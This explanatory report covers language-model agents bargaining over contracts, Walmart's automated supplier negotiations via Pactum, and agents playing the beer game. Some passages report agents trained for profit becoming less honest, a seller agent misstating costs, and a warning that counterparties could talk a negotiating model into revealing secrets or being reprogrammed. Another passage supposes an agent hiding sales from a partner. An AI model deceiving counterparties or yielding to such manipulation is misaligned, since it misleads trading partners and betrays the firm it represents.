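Qwen3-Max got the largest share as a buyer whichever model was selling, and conceded the most as a seller whichever model was buying. Liang and Xu instead present Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest buyer across providers, with an average of 66.7%. But that average includes Gemini's matches against Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, while Qwen3-Max's average excludes matches against itself. Qwen3-Max took more than four rounds to reach agreement with the other two companies' sellers, so a buyer who needs a quick agreement might still prefer Gemini.

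The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they differ. Gemini 3 Pro tended to open by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs, and Qwen3-Max as a seller mostly quoted a price a little above cost. The study can't show what in the models' training produced these differences. Persuasive language doesn't fully explain them, because buyers using Alibaba's models still took the largest share, about 67% on average, when agents could exchange only numbers. But OpenAI's and Google's models swapped ranks, with buyers' shares of about 52% and 46%. This was largely due to GPT-4o-mini, whose share as a buyer against copies of itself rose from 39.8% to 64.1% without messages.

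Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one earned more, much as Opus did better than Haiku in Project Deal. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu conclude that this advantage does not hold across providers, but their evidence is limited because all the cross-provider matches were between flagships. Those matches show that models of similar rank can bargain very differently, and that a highly ranked model can be a poor choice for one of the two roles. They did not test one company's flagship against another's mid-tier model.

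Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, found a similarly loose connection between a model's size and its results. Ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters played five games against each other, and the correlation between size and score was only 0.37. One game was an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. A 3-billion-parameter model consistently did so and scored at least as well as the 70-billion-parameter one. A firm should therefore test the specific pairing and role it plans to use. In this study, running a match more than about 150 times revealed no further differences between models.

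The test should also give each side only the information it will have in practice. Liang and Xu's prompts gave both agents the profit formulas, the production cost and the resale price, but a real buyer seldom knows its supplier's cost. Erdogan and colleagues tested the effect of such disclosure on newer models bargaining over a single price, scoring an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. When agents learned the exact value and cost, instead of only whether a profitable deal existed, GPT-6 Sol's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Extra information can also hurt the agent that receives it, as in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, where sellers who were told the buyer's priorities got worse deals.

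### Patience as a setting

A person's discount factor reflects their real cost of delay, but an agent's is a number in its prompt, which the principal can set differently from its own. Liang and Xu call the prompted factor strategic patience and the principal's real cost of delay economic patience. They set one side's prompted factor to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, kept the other side's at 0.9, and calculated what the principal would earn given its real cost of delay.

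When the principal lost little by waiting (a real discount factor of 0.9), all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated the principal's patience accurately. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt understated it, with GPT-5-mini gaining about $234. Depending on the model, buyers given the understated figure agreed sooner, failed less often or got better terms. When the principal lost more by waiting (a real factor of 0.7), seven of the nine models did better as sellers if the prompt overstated the factor as 0.9.

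Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, so some of the gain is probably luck. A firm using this method should choose the setting on one batch of simulated negotiations and measure the gain on another. Liang and Xu also told each agent the other's discount factor, which measures how patient it is. A real supplier that claims to be in no hurry may be bluffing, and they did not test negotiations where patience is private.

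They report that patience explains 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that their design produced. The design varied the buyer's type, the first proposer, the model's tier and the patience settings. Together these four factors explained only about 15% of the total variation, so patience explained about 14% of the total. Their calculation did not include the provider.

The figure also depends on the range of patience the researchers tested. The buyer's average share was 51.5% when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9 and 51.3% when the buyer's was 0.7, although in equilibrium it should have fallen from about 51% to 25%. The share changed substantially only when one side had a factor of 0.4, falling to 40.2% when that side was the buyer and rising to 70.9% when it was the seller. Patience would have explained almost nothing if the researchers had varied only the buyer's factor, between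 0.7 and 0.9. A factor of 0.4 means losing 60% of the remaining value every round, and few businesses would lose that much between one message and the next.

### When both owners tune their agents

If a buyer can gain by changing its agent's patience, so can the seller, but Liang and Xu did not study what happens when both do. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agents as a game that the owners play before their agents meet. Each owner chooses a model, a prompt and tools, and its payoff is its expected return from the negotiation minus the cost of the agent. The likely outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither owner can gain by changing only its own choice.

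In their invented example, two companies negotiate a contract. Each chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and the second company can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. With two expensive models and no tool, the companies earn 3.91 and 4.23. But the first company can save money by switching to the cheap model, which raises its payoff to 4.84 and lowers the second company's to 2.24. The second company then does best with a cheap model and the tool, and both end up with 3.90. Neither can now raise its payoff by changing only its own choice, although both earned more with two expensive models and no tool.

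Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a platform or regulator should sometimes intervene in this choice. If a platform bans the tool, both companies choose the cheap model and earn 4.62 and 3.85, so their combined earnings rise from 7.80 to 8.47. But the company that loses the tool earns 0.05 less than before, so it would object unless the other company shared its gain.

They also built such a game from recorded negotiations between 13 older models. Allowing only Google's models raised the owners' combined payoff by about 11%, provided the platform also excluded Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, the game had another equilibrium in which both owners chose it and were worse off than with no restriction. A platform that restricts the choice of models therefore needs good data on how the models perform against each other. Giving the owners vouchers if both followed the platform's recommendation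 raised the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original combined payoff.

Liang and Xu's averages suggest that patience need not lead to such a race. Suppose both sides have a real discount factor of 0.7, but the seller's prompt sets it to 0.9. If the buyer also switches to 0.9, its share barely changes, but the average negotiation lengthens from 3.09 to 3.39 rounds. The delay reduces the value of a surplus of 100 from about 47 to 43, so the average buyer has no reason to copy the seller. However, three of the nine models did better as buyers with the higher setting.

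Training agents to bargain may be riskier than prompting them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training agents for bargaining profit made them stronger but less honest. Buyers and sellers trained together became aggressive instead of compromising. Sellers gained the advantage, and the total gains were lower than for untrained agents.

Owners don't know the payoffs in advance, so they also have to find out which agent works best. Mammadli and colleagues tested programs that choose a model for each round based on earlier results. The best program used a simple method that increasingly picks whichever model has done well so far, but it still earned less than using the best single model throughout.

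### A profit check before a contract binds

Liang and Xu instructed every agent not to accept a contract with a negative expected profit. Baseline models still did so in 19.2% of their agreements. The rate was 36.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one baseline model that reasons at length before it answers. The other two are also the oldest models in the study, so the difference may have more than one cause. Flagship models made no contracts with an expected loss when negotiating with copies of themselves, but they made three in 1,440 negotiations with flagships from other providers, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

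The buyer took the loss in 109 of the 138 loss-making cases in the main experiment, probably because its calculation is harder. A seller only has to compare the payment with its costs, while a buyer must estimate sales. One low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units and reasoned that this left a small profit, but its expected revenue was $2,161, an expected loss of $239. Measured by surplus alone, this contract is perfect, because 40 units is the ideal quantity. In another case, a seller offered 45 units for $900 and told the buyer that this covered the seller's costs, which were $1,350.

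Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for both parties. In each of these examples, the losing side wrote the offer itself. The check should therefore run before an agent sends an offer as well as before it accepts one. It should be ordinary software outside the model, with these inputs:

- the quantity and total payment, taken from the formal offer and not from the conversation
- for a seller, the current cost of production and delivery
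- for a buyer, the resale price, the demand forecast with its uncertainty, and any stock already owned or on order
- the minimum acceptable profit, based on the principal's best alternative

The software calculates each offer's expected profit and blocks the offer if that profit is below the minimum. The agent can then try again, but if it keeps failing or an input is missing, the case should go to a person.

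The buyer's check needs to account for existing orders because two contracts that are each profitable alone can lose money together. Suppose a buyer with low demand agrees to pay each of two suppliers $1,500 for 40 units. Either contract alone has an expected profit of $661, but together they cost $3,000 for stock that will bring in about $2,400.

The check can also miss a bad contract if the demand forecast is wrong. A contract for 40 units at $1,900 has an expected profit of $261 if demand averages 40, but an expected loss of $150 if it averages 30. The software should recalculate the profit under a pessimistic forecast and ask for approval if the result is a large loss.

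In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit where the total payment belonged. A buyer's check would accept "40 units for $45" as an excellent deal, so it should also reject implausibly good offers.

A contract can pass the check and still be a poor one. Qwen3-Max sellers made no loss but kept less than 9% of the surplus when the buyer was also Qwen3-Max. A minimum based on a competing offer would catch some of these cases, but the experiment had no competing offers.

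Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval rules and cost databases found in commercial procurement systems, so the 19.2% measures what baseline models do without such protection, not how often companies sign loss-making contracts. Their contract had only two terms, which makes its profit easy to calculate. Real supply contracts include delivery dates, returns and penalties, and a $300 penalty for late payment would turn the $261 profit in the example above into a $39 loss. If the software can't put a price on a clause, it should send the contract to a person.

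## Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers

Walmart uses software from Pactum, an Estonian company founded in 2019, to negotiate with suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a human buyer's time. Unlike the agents in Liang and Xu's experiment, this software deals with real businesses that can reject its offers. However, almost every published figure comes from Pactum, Walmart or researchers who worked with Walmart.

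### Which contracts Walmart chose

Large companies usually negotiate only with their major suppliers, which typically make up 20% of the suppliers and 80% of the spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. The many "tail-end" suppliers get standard terms that they can only accept or refuse. A 3% saving on a $10,000 contract is only $300, which would hardly pay for a buyer's time. In *Using AI to Reach Agreement*, Pactum's chief executive, Martin Rand, gives Lyons the example of a company with 5,000 sites and 19 kinds of pressure washing, which makes 95,000 prices for a single service.

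Walmart was Pactum's first customer and began with this group. Chain Store Age reported that the first pilot would involve vendors of low-volume, niche products. The supply chain association ASCM described a pilot in Canada that covered goods and services Walmart uses but does not resell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. Walmart already had accurate data on payment terms for these contracts.

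The company later extended the automated negotiations to mid-sized suppliers and more countries. MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that by 2025 Walmart's AI was negotiating replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items, which suggests it had moved on to goods for resale. Procurement Magazine (2026) reports that Walmart uses Pactum on a large scale to negotiate payment terms and price discounts.

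### How buyers set the permitted range

Before a negotiation starts, the buyer's staff decide which terms are open and how far each can move. Fortune (2021) described companies working out their targets, trade-offs and red lines with Pactum's staff. For example, a business unit might agree to pay earlier in exchange for a lower price, or offer 60 days' written notice in place of a clause that lets it end the contract at will.

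In *The Required Components of Autonomous Negotiations Platform*, Pactum co-founder Kaspar Korjus calls the set of negotiable terms the contract space. A value function assigns a value to each setting of each term, based on its worth to the buyer. The software can add up these values to rank whole contracts and discard any that would lose the buyer money, much as the profit check that Liang and Xu recommend would do.

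The software can also make several offers at once that are worth the same to the buyer but not to the supplier. The supplier's choice then shows what it cares about. Suppose a retailer buys $365,000 of goods a year from a supplier and pays after 30 days. The retailer borrows at 5% and the supplier at 12%. Paying 30 days later leaves an extra $30,000 with the retailer all year, which saves it $1,500 in interest and costs the supplier $3,600. The retailer could make these three offers:

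| Offer | Retailer's annual gain | Supplier's annual gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after 60 days, no discount | $1,500 | −$3,600 |
| Payment after 30 days, $1,500 discount | $1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Immediate payment, $3,000 discount | $1,500 | +$600 |

Only immediate payment creates a surplus, because it shifts the borrowing to the party that borrows more cheaply. Longer payment terms create a combined loss whenever the supplier pays a higher interest rate than the retailer, as small firms usually do. A supplier may still accept them in return for something else. Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach* illustrates this with a supplier that agrees to be paid after 75 days instead of 30 in exchange for an invitation to bid whenever the buyer asks for quotes or proposals. An invitation is worth much less than an order, so whether the supplier gains depends on the business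 it later wins.

Pactum also calculates that paying ten days later on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million. This is cash the buyer holds for longer, not profit. At 5% interest, holding it is worth about $1.4 million a year, and the suppliers have to finance the same amount.

### From invitation to signature

A negotiation can start when a buyer requests a purchase or when a condition the client agreed to in advance is met. In Korjus's example, the software would ask dairy suppliers for lower prices if dairy prices fell by 30% within four months.

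The supplier receives a link to a chat page with the buyer's logo and colours. *Your next contract negotiation might be with a machine* (Korjus, 2025) explains that the link works for a limited number of days and that the supplier can leave the chat and return from any device. The supplier replies by typing text or numbers, or by choosing from a list of answers.

People can step in at several points. Buyers may review an invitation before it goes out, or pick the winner after several suppliers have agreed to terms. If a supplier needs help, the software opens a ticket for support staff. Pactum's current product passes anything outside the set limits to the client's team. Korjus reported that 96% of clients' negotiations needed no human involvement. Pactum's website dates his article to December 2025, but he writes about 2021 as the future, so the figure describes a very early version of the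 software. It also measures automation rather than success, since a supplier can refuse a deal without staff being involved.

Once the supplier accepts, the software writes the contract and sends it to both parties to sign. At Maersk, the shipping company, a human expert approves the agreement. The MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics reports that Walmart's replenishment deals need no such approval. Walmart's staff therefore in effect make their decision when they set the range, while the supplier still decides on the actual contract. In Project Deal, neither side reviewed a deal before it was final.

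### Fixed rules and language models

Liang and Xu describe Walmart as using Pactum's "LLM agents" (agents built on large language models), but Pactum's Rand gave a different account in the interview with Lyons, which dates from 2024 or later. He said that a rule-based bot talked to suppliers while language models sifted data in the background. He called it "impossible today" to have a language model negotiate, because the other side could persuade it to reveal the company's secrets or reprogram it through conversation.

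Korjus gives language models a larger role. They find opportunities for negotiation, add information to supplier profiles and personalise messages. Rules still calculate the offers and choose the strategy, and clients review the wording sent in their name. A program with fixed rules makes the same offer whenever it has the same inputs, but if someone enters the wrong value for a payment day, thousands of suppliers could receive the same bad offer. MIT Sloan Management Review therefore goes too far when it describes the outcomes of such tools as deterministic, "thus eliminating the possibility of surprise results".

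The Canadian pilot and the results published in 2023 therefore came from the rule-based system. Pactum now markets its products as agents and digital workers, but it does not break down its recent figures by version. Walmart's results are not evidence that language models can bargain well in commercial use.

### Agreements and savings

The main published results for Walmart are:

| Negotiations | Suppliers that agreed | Average saving | Reported by |
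|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot in Canada | 64% of participants | 1.5% | ASCM |
| Pactum's figures, January 2023 | 68% | 3% | PYMNTS |
| Tail-end and mid-sized suppliers, 2023 | not given | 7–10% | MIT Sloan Management Review |

In the pilot, Walmart had aimed for agreement with only 20% of suppliers. Agreements took 11 days on average, and Walmart also got longer payment terms. The figures for January 2023 come from a Pactum press release cited in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*.

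The rise from 1.5% to 7–10% does not show that the software improved, because Walmart had meanwhile extended it to larger suppliers and other countries. The baseline is also unclear. It could be last year's price, which moves with the market, or a supplier's first quote, which may have been high. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that Walmart International automated negotiations over more than $7 billion of spending and gained at least 5% compared with traditional negotiation. These figures include electronic auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other, so they do not measure the chatbot alone.

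ASCM's 64% agreement rate counts only the suppliers that took part, and some suppliers never respond. Pactum reports that 63% of the suppliers it contacts across all its clients' campaigns start a negotiation. If 64% of those agreed, the software would reach agreement with about 40 of every 100 suppliers contacted. Pactum also advertises a median gain of 30 payment days, but this figure covers only suppliers that improved their terms and would be lower if it included those that refused.

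Nobody independent appears to have checked these results. Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity, who wrote *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, had earlier studied the system in a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article with Michael DeWitt, Walmart's vice president for strategic sourcing. Their university's Walton College describes the study as a partnership with Walmart. Pactum also has a financial interest. According to Fortune, in 2021 it charged a fee for each successful negotiation, which rewarded it for the number of agreements as well as their quality.

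Walmart could measure the effect more reliably by inviting a random half of eligible suppliers to negotiate with the automated system now and the rest a year later. Comparing the two groups' prices would remove the effect of inflation. Walmart could also compare how many suppliers in each group stayed and how often they delivered late, to check whether the savings came with less reliable supply. Pactum already runs randomised tests of its messages and offers, so this would need little new technology.

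### How suppliers' interests enter

Walmart's goals are specified explicitly in the software, but information about the supplier is only indirect. Walmart decides in advance which concessions to offer, such as earlier payment or a chance to sell more. The supplier reveals its preferences by choosing among offers and making counteroffers. The software doesn't require the supplier's costs or the lowest price the supplier can afford, so it will record a success even if the supplier's owner agrees to a discount that leaves no profit.

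The supplier's main protection is its ability to refuse. Korjus writes that the parties reach a deal only if both prefer it to walking away. But a small firm that depends on Walmart may accept worse terms because it fears losing the customer. Refusing also may not end the negotiation, since Pactum's software lets a client use one click to relaunch talks with suppliers that declined.

The software also uses what it learns about suppliers to benefit the buyer. Korjus explains that in negotiations over freight rates, for example, it lowers its opening offer if hauliers tend to accept the first one, and raises it if nobody will take the job. If one haulier accepts quickly, the next can therefore be offered less.

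Suppliers seem to like the system. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 67% found it easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counteroffer. FOX Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* cites a Bloomberg report from April 2023 that about 75% preferred the chatbot to a human. Pactum later published a figure of 82% for a Walmart campaign on payment terms, without a date or sample size. Pactum's *5 Reasons Why Suppliers Prefer Negotiating with AI* (2026) gives 85% for an unnamed "leading global retailer".

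These survey results cannot be assumed to hold for the suppliers that refused. Suppose the 75% preference figure covers only suppliers that agreed, and that these were 68% of participants. Suppliers that preferred the chatbot would then make up 51% of all participants if none of those that refused preferred it, and 83% if all of them did. Including suppliers that never opened the link would widen this range further.

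The comparison with a human negotiator is also partly hypothetical, because many tail-end suppliers had never had a chance to negotiate with Walmart. They may have preferred the chatbot to having nobody to talk to, which is a benefit but doesn't show that they got good terms. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on Pactum's work with Walmart and Maersk mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships. A survey of suppliers that refused or stopped replying could show whether the cause was the terms, the software or a wrong email address.

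### When suppliers bring their own agents

In August 2026, a framework from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the supplier side of Walmart's negotiations as "currently human" and automation of both sides as a near-term extension. The other available accounts agree that the supplier side is human. MIT Sloan Management Review refers to a human representing the supplier, and Pactum wrote in July 2026 that suppliers can answer from their phones and pause to consult colleagues. However, the framework links its statement to a Pactum product page that doesn't cover how suppliers prepare their answers.

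A person negotiating with Walmart's bot may also be passing on a program's decisions. Rand told Lyons that one large supplier's staff were already using what was basically an Excel algorithm to answer the bot, and that the supplier had suggested building its own bot. An employee could just as easily paste Walmart's offers into a chatbot and copy back the replies.

A supplier's agent could learn more from the offers than most people would. In the example above, the retailer values a 30-day delay in payment and a $1,500 discount equally. Because the delay leaves the retailer with an extra $30,000, an agent that knew the offers were equivalent could work out that the retailer values money at 5% a year. It could then ask for the terms that cost the retailer little and help the supplier most. This might increase the surplus, but it would also help the supplier claim more of it.

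Agents could also exploit rules that respond to refusals. If many hauliers used similar agents and all rejected the first offer, the software would raise its opening price even though the hauliers had never agreed to act together. Pactum would need to distinguish a real shortage of trucks from agents that have learned to refuse first offers.

Small suppliers would face risks too. Rand's objection to negotiating with a language model applies equally to a supplier's agent, which might reveal the lowest price its owner would accept. A cheap model might also agree to a loss-making deal, as the weaker models did in Liang and Xu's experiment. An owner who still reads and signs each contract has a chance to catch the mistake, but if the agent can sign too, the supplier needs firm limits outside the model, as Walmart has.

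Rand expects agents on both sides to renegotiate whenever commodity prices or demand change. The parties would then need to agree on how often terms can change and exactly what they mean. For example, a supplier's agent might count a 60-day payment period from delivery, while Walmart's software counts it from the invoice.

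## AI agents running a simulated supply chain in the beer game

A contract between one buyer and one seller covers a single step in a supply chain, but goods usually pass through several firms, and each firm bases its orders on the orders it receives. Since the 1960s, business schools have used the beer game to teach the problems this causes. In the game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Researchers have recently given these roles to language-model agents.

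### Why orders swing more than demand

Each week, a player receives an order from the stage below, ships what it can and decides how much to order from the stage above. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. Their shared goal is to keep the whole chain's costs low. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which an order takes one week to reach the next stage and the goods take two more weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight a week from the fifth week on.

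Suppose there are no delays, and each stage orders the amount it was asked for, plus any increase or minus any decrease since the previous request. When customer demand rises from 4 to 8, the retailer orders 8 + 4 = 12. The wholesaler's incoming order rises from 4 to 12, so it orders 12 + 8 = 20. The distributor then orders 36 and the factory brews 68. If customers keep buying 8, the retailer's next order is 8. The wholesaler sees a drop of 4 and orders 4, while the distributor orders nothing and the factory brews nothing. This growth in swings along the chain is called the bullwhip effect.

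The rule is not absurd. A retailer that receives 4 cases and sells 8 ends the week with 4 fewer in stock, so it orders 8 to meet next week's demand and 4 to refill the shelf. *EnterpriseBench* (2026), which tests one agent in a chain where formulas run the other stages, uses a similar rule for those stages:

order = demand + α × (target stock − current stock) + β × unfilled orders

The settings α and β determine how quickly a stage corrects a shortage. With α = 1 and no unfilled orders, the retailer orders 12, as before.

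But this formula ignores goods already on their way. Since new orders take three weeks to arrive, the retailer's stock is 4 cases short after the first week, 8 after the second and 12 after the third. The retailer therefore orders 24 extra cases over the three weeks, when 12 would make up the shortfall. Human players often make the same mistake.

### How the agents compared with students

Long and colleagues first reported their experiments in the 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, with costs up to 67% lower than those of human teams. The longer 2026 paper reports reductions of up to 80% after adding a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series. In each game, four copies of one model took the four roles. Every week, each copy received data on its own stock, unfilled orders and recent deliveries, and returned the number of cases to order. The researchers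 ran the games 30 times.

The table shows the average total cost of a 20-week game in dollars. The human average was $3,207.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | 7,093 | 2,142 | 2,080 | 728 |
| Spending limit | 4,351 | 1,608 | 1,235 | 708 |
| Current customer demand shared | 4,383 | 1,765 | 1,559 | 678 |
| Reworded goal | 3,956 | 2,620 | 1,758 | 1,236 |
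| Spending limit and shared demand | not given | 1,596 | 1,063 | 652 |

The human average comes from 11 teams of Georgia Tech students. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which students and experienced managers played about equally well. But a few games with very high costs pull the average up. Costs ranged from $696 to $8,785, with a median of $1,735, and seven of the 11 teams did better than GPT-5 mini's average without changes. The researchers had excluded a twelfth team, whose costs reached $208,920. Qwen's result is more convincing, since only one team beat its average without changes and none beat its best version. However, the paper lists the model as Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in a results table, so anyone repeating the experiment would need to find out which was used.

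### What lowered average cost

Choosing a better model made the most difference. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70%. Larger models were not always better. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had an average cost of $11,743, about 16 times that of the tiny Qwen model. Microsoft's Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 could not play reliably, breaking basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

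A spending limit, which stops a stage from placing huge orders when it runs out of stock, reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. It saved only 3% for Qwen in the 20-week game, where there was less panic buying to prevent.

Long and colleagues added a coordinator that could see the whole chain and share selected data but did not place orders. Telling every stage what customers had bought that week lowered costs for all four models in the table. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of how much demand varied cut GPT-4o mini's costs further, to $2,171, but the more advanced models did worse with this than with current demand alone. Sharing stock data often made the swings larger.

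People seem to use stock data better than AI agents do. Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that sharing it reduced the bullwhip effect among human players but did not remove it, and *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) sets up the same comparison with language models as the players. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which mixes models that reason more and less deeply in the same chain, reports that self-interested agents made the chain less efficient and that sharing information reduced this loss. The benefit probably depends on both the model and the data, so a firm should test each type of data before adding it to an agent's prompt.

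The form of the message may matter too. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents that told each other their orders and their reasons still over- and under-reacted. Under the protocol, each agent also states how its decision would change if conditions did, such as whether it expects a jump in demand to last. Software combines these statements into a few shared figures, including a stock target, that guide everyone's orders. This reduced the swings. Long and colleagues cite work by Jannelli and colleagues on agents that try to reach a consensus, but they did not test a coordinator that sets the orders.

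Changing the prompt was the least predictable intervention. The researchers replaced the goal of minimising total costs with a more specific one, minimising the weighted average of backlog and holding costs. This cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44%. Their figures show costs rising by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, although they describe the effect on advanced models as negligible.

### What prevented very bad runs

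A low average can hide an occasional very bad result, a risk that Long and colleagues measured in a longer, 25-week game. The last column of the table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average.

| | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
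| Qwen | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with spending limit | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after extra training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

Human results also varied widely, with a coefficient of variation of about 93% across the 11 student teams in the shorter game. That figure compares different people, though, while each row of the table describes one system facing the same demand every time. Low variation isn't enough by itself either. In the 20-week game, GPT-4o mini had the lowest variation of the models tested, at 13%, because its costs were consistently high.

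The differences between runs came from the agents themselves, since Qwen's orders varied even when customers bought exactly four cases every week. The variation was slight at the retailer and much larger at the distributor and factory. If a retailer agent orders six cases in one run and four in another, the wholesaler's stock differs between the runs, which affects its later orders. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip.

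They use a simplified mathematical model to show how it grows. Each stage forecasts demand by giving a weight λ to the latest order it received and the rest to its previous forecast. It then keeps enough stock, on hand or on the way, to cover θ weeks of that forecast. At each stage, the variance of orders (the square of the standard deviation) grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ).

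With a three-week delay and weekly orders, θ is usually 4. Even if λ is 0.1, Γ is about 1.97, so the variance nearly doubles at each stage and is at least 15 times as high at the factory as in customer demand. Random variation in an agent's own decisions grows by the same factor as it moves up the chain, and each stage adds its own. The model allows negative orders, which a real firm can't place, so the factor is only a rough guide.

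A common remedy for erratic answers is to ask a model the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, but the variation remained. The model probably produced several different orders about equally often, so the most frequent one could still change each time.

The spending limit worked much better. In the longer game, it lowered Qwen's average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%. But the researchers set the limit at twice the total customer demand, which a real firm wouldn't know in advance. Customers bought 184 cases over the 25 weeks. If the limit is counted in cases, a firm that expected demand to stay at 4 a week would have set it at 200, leaving almost nothing to rebuild its stock. It would be more realistic for a firm to update the limit as demand changes, but the limit might then also rise during a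 false alarm.

Extra training gave the lowest average and maximum. The researchers had Qwen play groups of games with randomly generated demand. They then adjusted the model to make decisions more likely if they led to lower costs than others in the group, and less likely if they led to higher costs. All four stages used copies of this one trained model, each seeing only local information when it played. Adding a spending limit brought a small further improvement. A firm can train a model this way only if it has access to the model's internal settings, which providers of closed models such as GPT-5 mini do not give.

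### Whose costs the agents minimise

In the classic game, all players are supposed to lower the chain's total cost, but independent firms care about their own costs. If a retailer orders 20 extra cases out of caution and the wholesaler has none to spare, the wholesaler pays $20 a week until it delivers, while the retailer pays nothing for them until they arrive.

The experiments do not test this conflict clearly. The example prompt in Long and colleagues' paper tells the retailer to minimise "your total supply chain costs", which could mean its own costs or everyone's. Long and colleagues also trained a separate model for each stage on that stage's costs alone, and the chain did worse than with no training. They conclude that stages need information about costs across the chain to learn to coordinate. But in the successful training, they also scored each stage's decisions on its own later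 costs, because this worked better than using the chain's total. The main difference was that all stages trained one shared model, which learned from every position in the chain. The improvement may have come from this shared experience rather than a shared goal.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests more directly whether agents will sacrifice their own gains to help others. An agent can collect a reward, or give it up and pay a fee to learn about a danger that affects a team-mate's decision. Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded every time, and teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents succeeded in 78% of cases. Teams of Fable 5 agents never succeeded, though only about half of that model's answers were in a valid format. A supply chain that relies on voluntary warnings could therefore work well with one model and fail with another.

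### How a contract can change the best order

Prices create another conflict. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes double marginalisation, in which each firm considers only its own profit margin and the chain as a whole earns less than it could.

Suppose a retailer sells a product for $100, any demand from 0 to 100 units is equally likely, and unsold units are worthless. The manufacturer makes each unit for $20 and charges the retailer $60. The retailer pays $60 for a chance to take in $100, so it should order another unit only if the chance of selling it is at least 60%, which means ordering 40 units. For the two firms together, a unit costs only $20, so it is worth making if the chance of selling it is at least 20%, and the best order for the chain is 80 units.

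Under a buy-back contract, the manufacturer could charge $68 per unit and refund $60 for each one left unsold. Under a revenue-sharing contract, it could charge $8 per unit and take 60% of the retailer's sales revenue. In both cases, the retailer earns $32 on each unit it sells and loses $8 on each one it doesn't, so it should keep ordering until the chance of selling the next unit falls to 20%.

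| Contract | Order | Retailer's expected profit | Manufacturer's expected profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price of $60 | 40 | $800 | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| Buy-back | 80 | $1,280 | $1,920 | $3,200 |
| Revenue sharing | 80 | $1,280 | $1,920 | $3,200 |

Both firms gain, and neither has to act against its own interests. But the manufacturer must be able to check the retailer's sales figures. Under revenue sharing, a retailer that hides a $100 sale keeps an extra $60, so an agent rewarded only for the retailer's profit would have a reason to hide sales.

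In laboratory experiments with people, both contracts improved on a plain wholesale price, but by less than theory predicts. No published experiment appears to have tested language-model agents under either contract. There is some reason to expect a similar shortfall, because models' orders drifted towards average demand in 2025 work by Liu and colleagues, cited by Liang and Xu. In the example above, an agent that moved halfway towards the average demand of 50 would order 45 units under the wholesale price and 65 under either of the other contracts. Either contract would then add $500 to the total profit instead of $800.

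Kirshner and colleagues (2025) studied which contract a model chooses when it is the principal and cannot be sure how hard the other party will work. Liang and Xu report that models preferred incentive contracts, which can be enforced, while people often chose bonus contracts, which depend on trust. The models' preference might suit a market where agents deal with strangers, but it could be a disadvantage where effort is hard to verify and the parties expect to work together for years. Because these contracts were about effort, the result does not show whether a model would offer a retailer a buy-back clause or set the right refund.

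### What the game leaves out

The beer game has one product and one firm at each stage. A distributor with hundreds of products has to divide its money and warehouse space among them. A limit on total spending would not stop an agent from buying too much of one product and leaving nothing for the rest.

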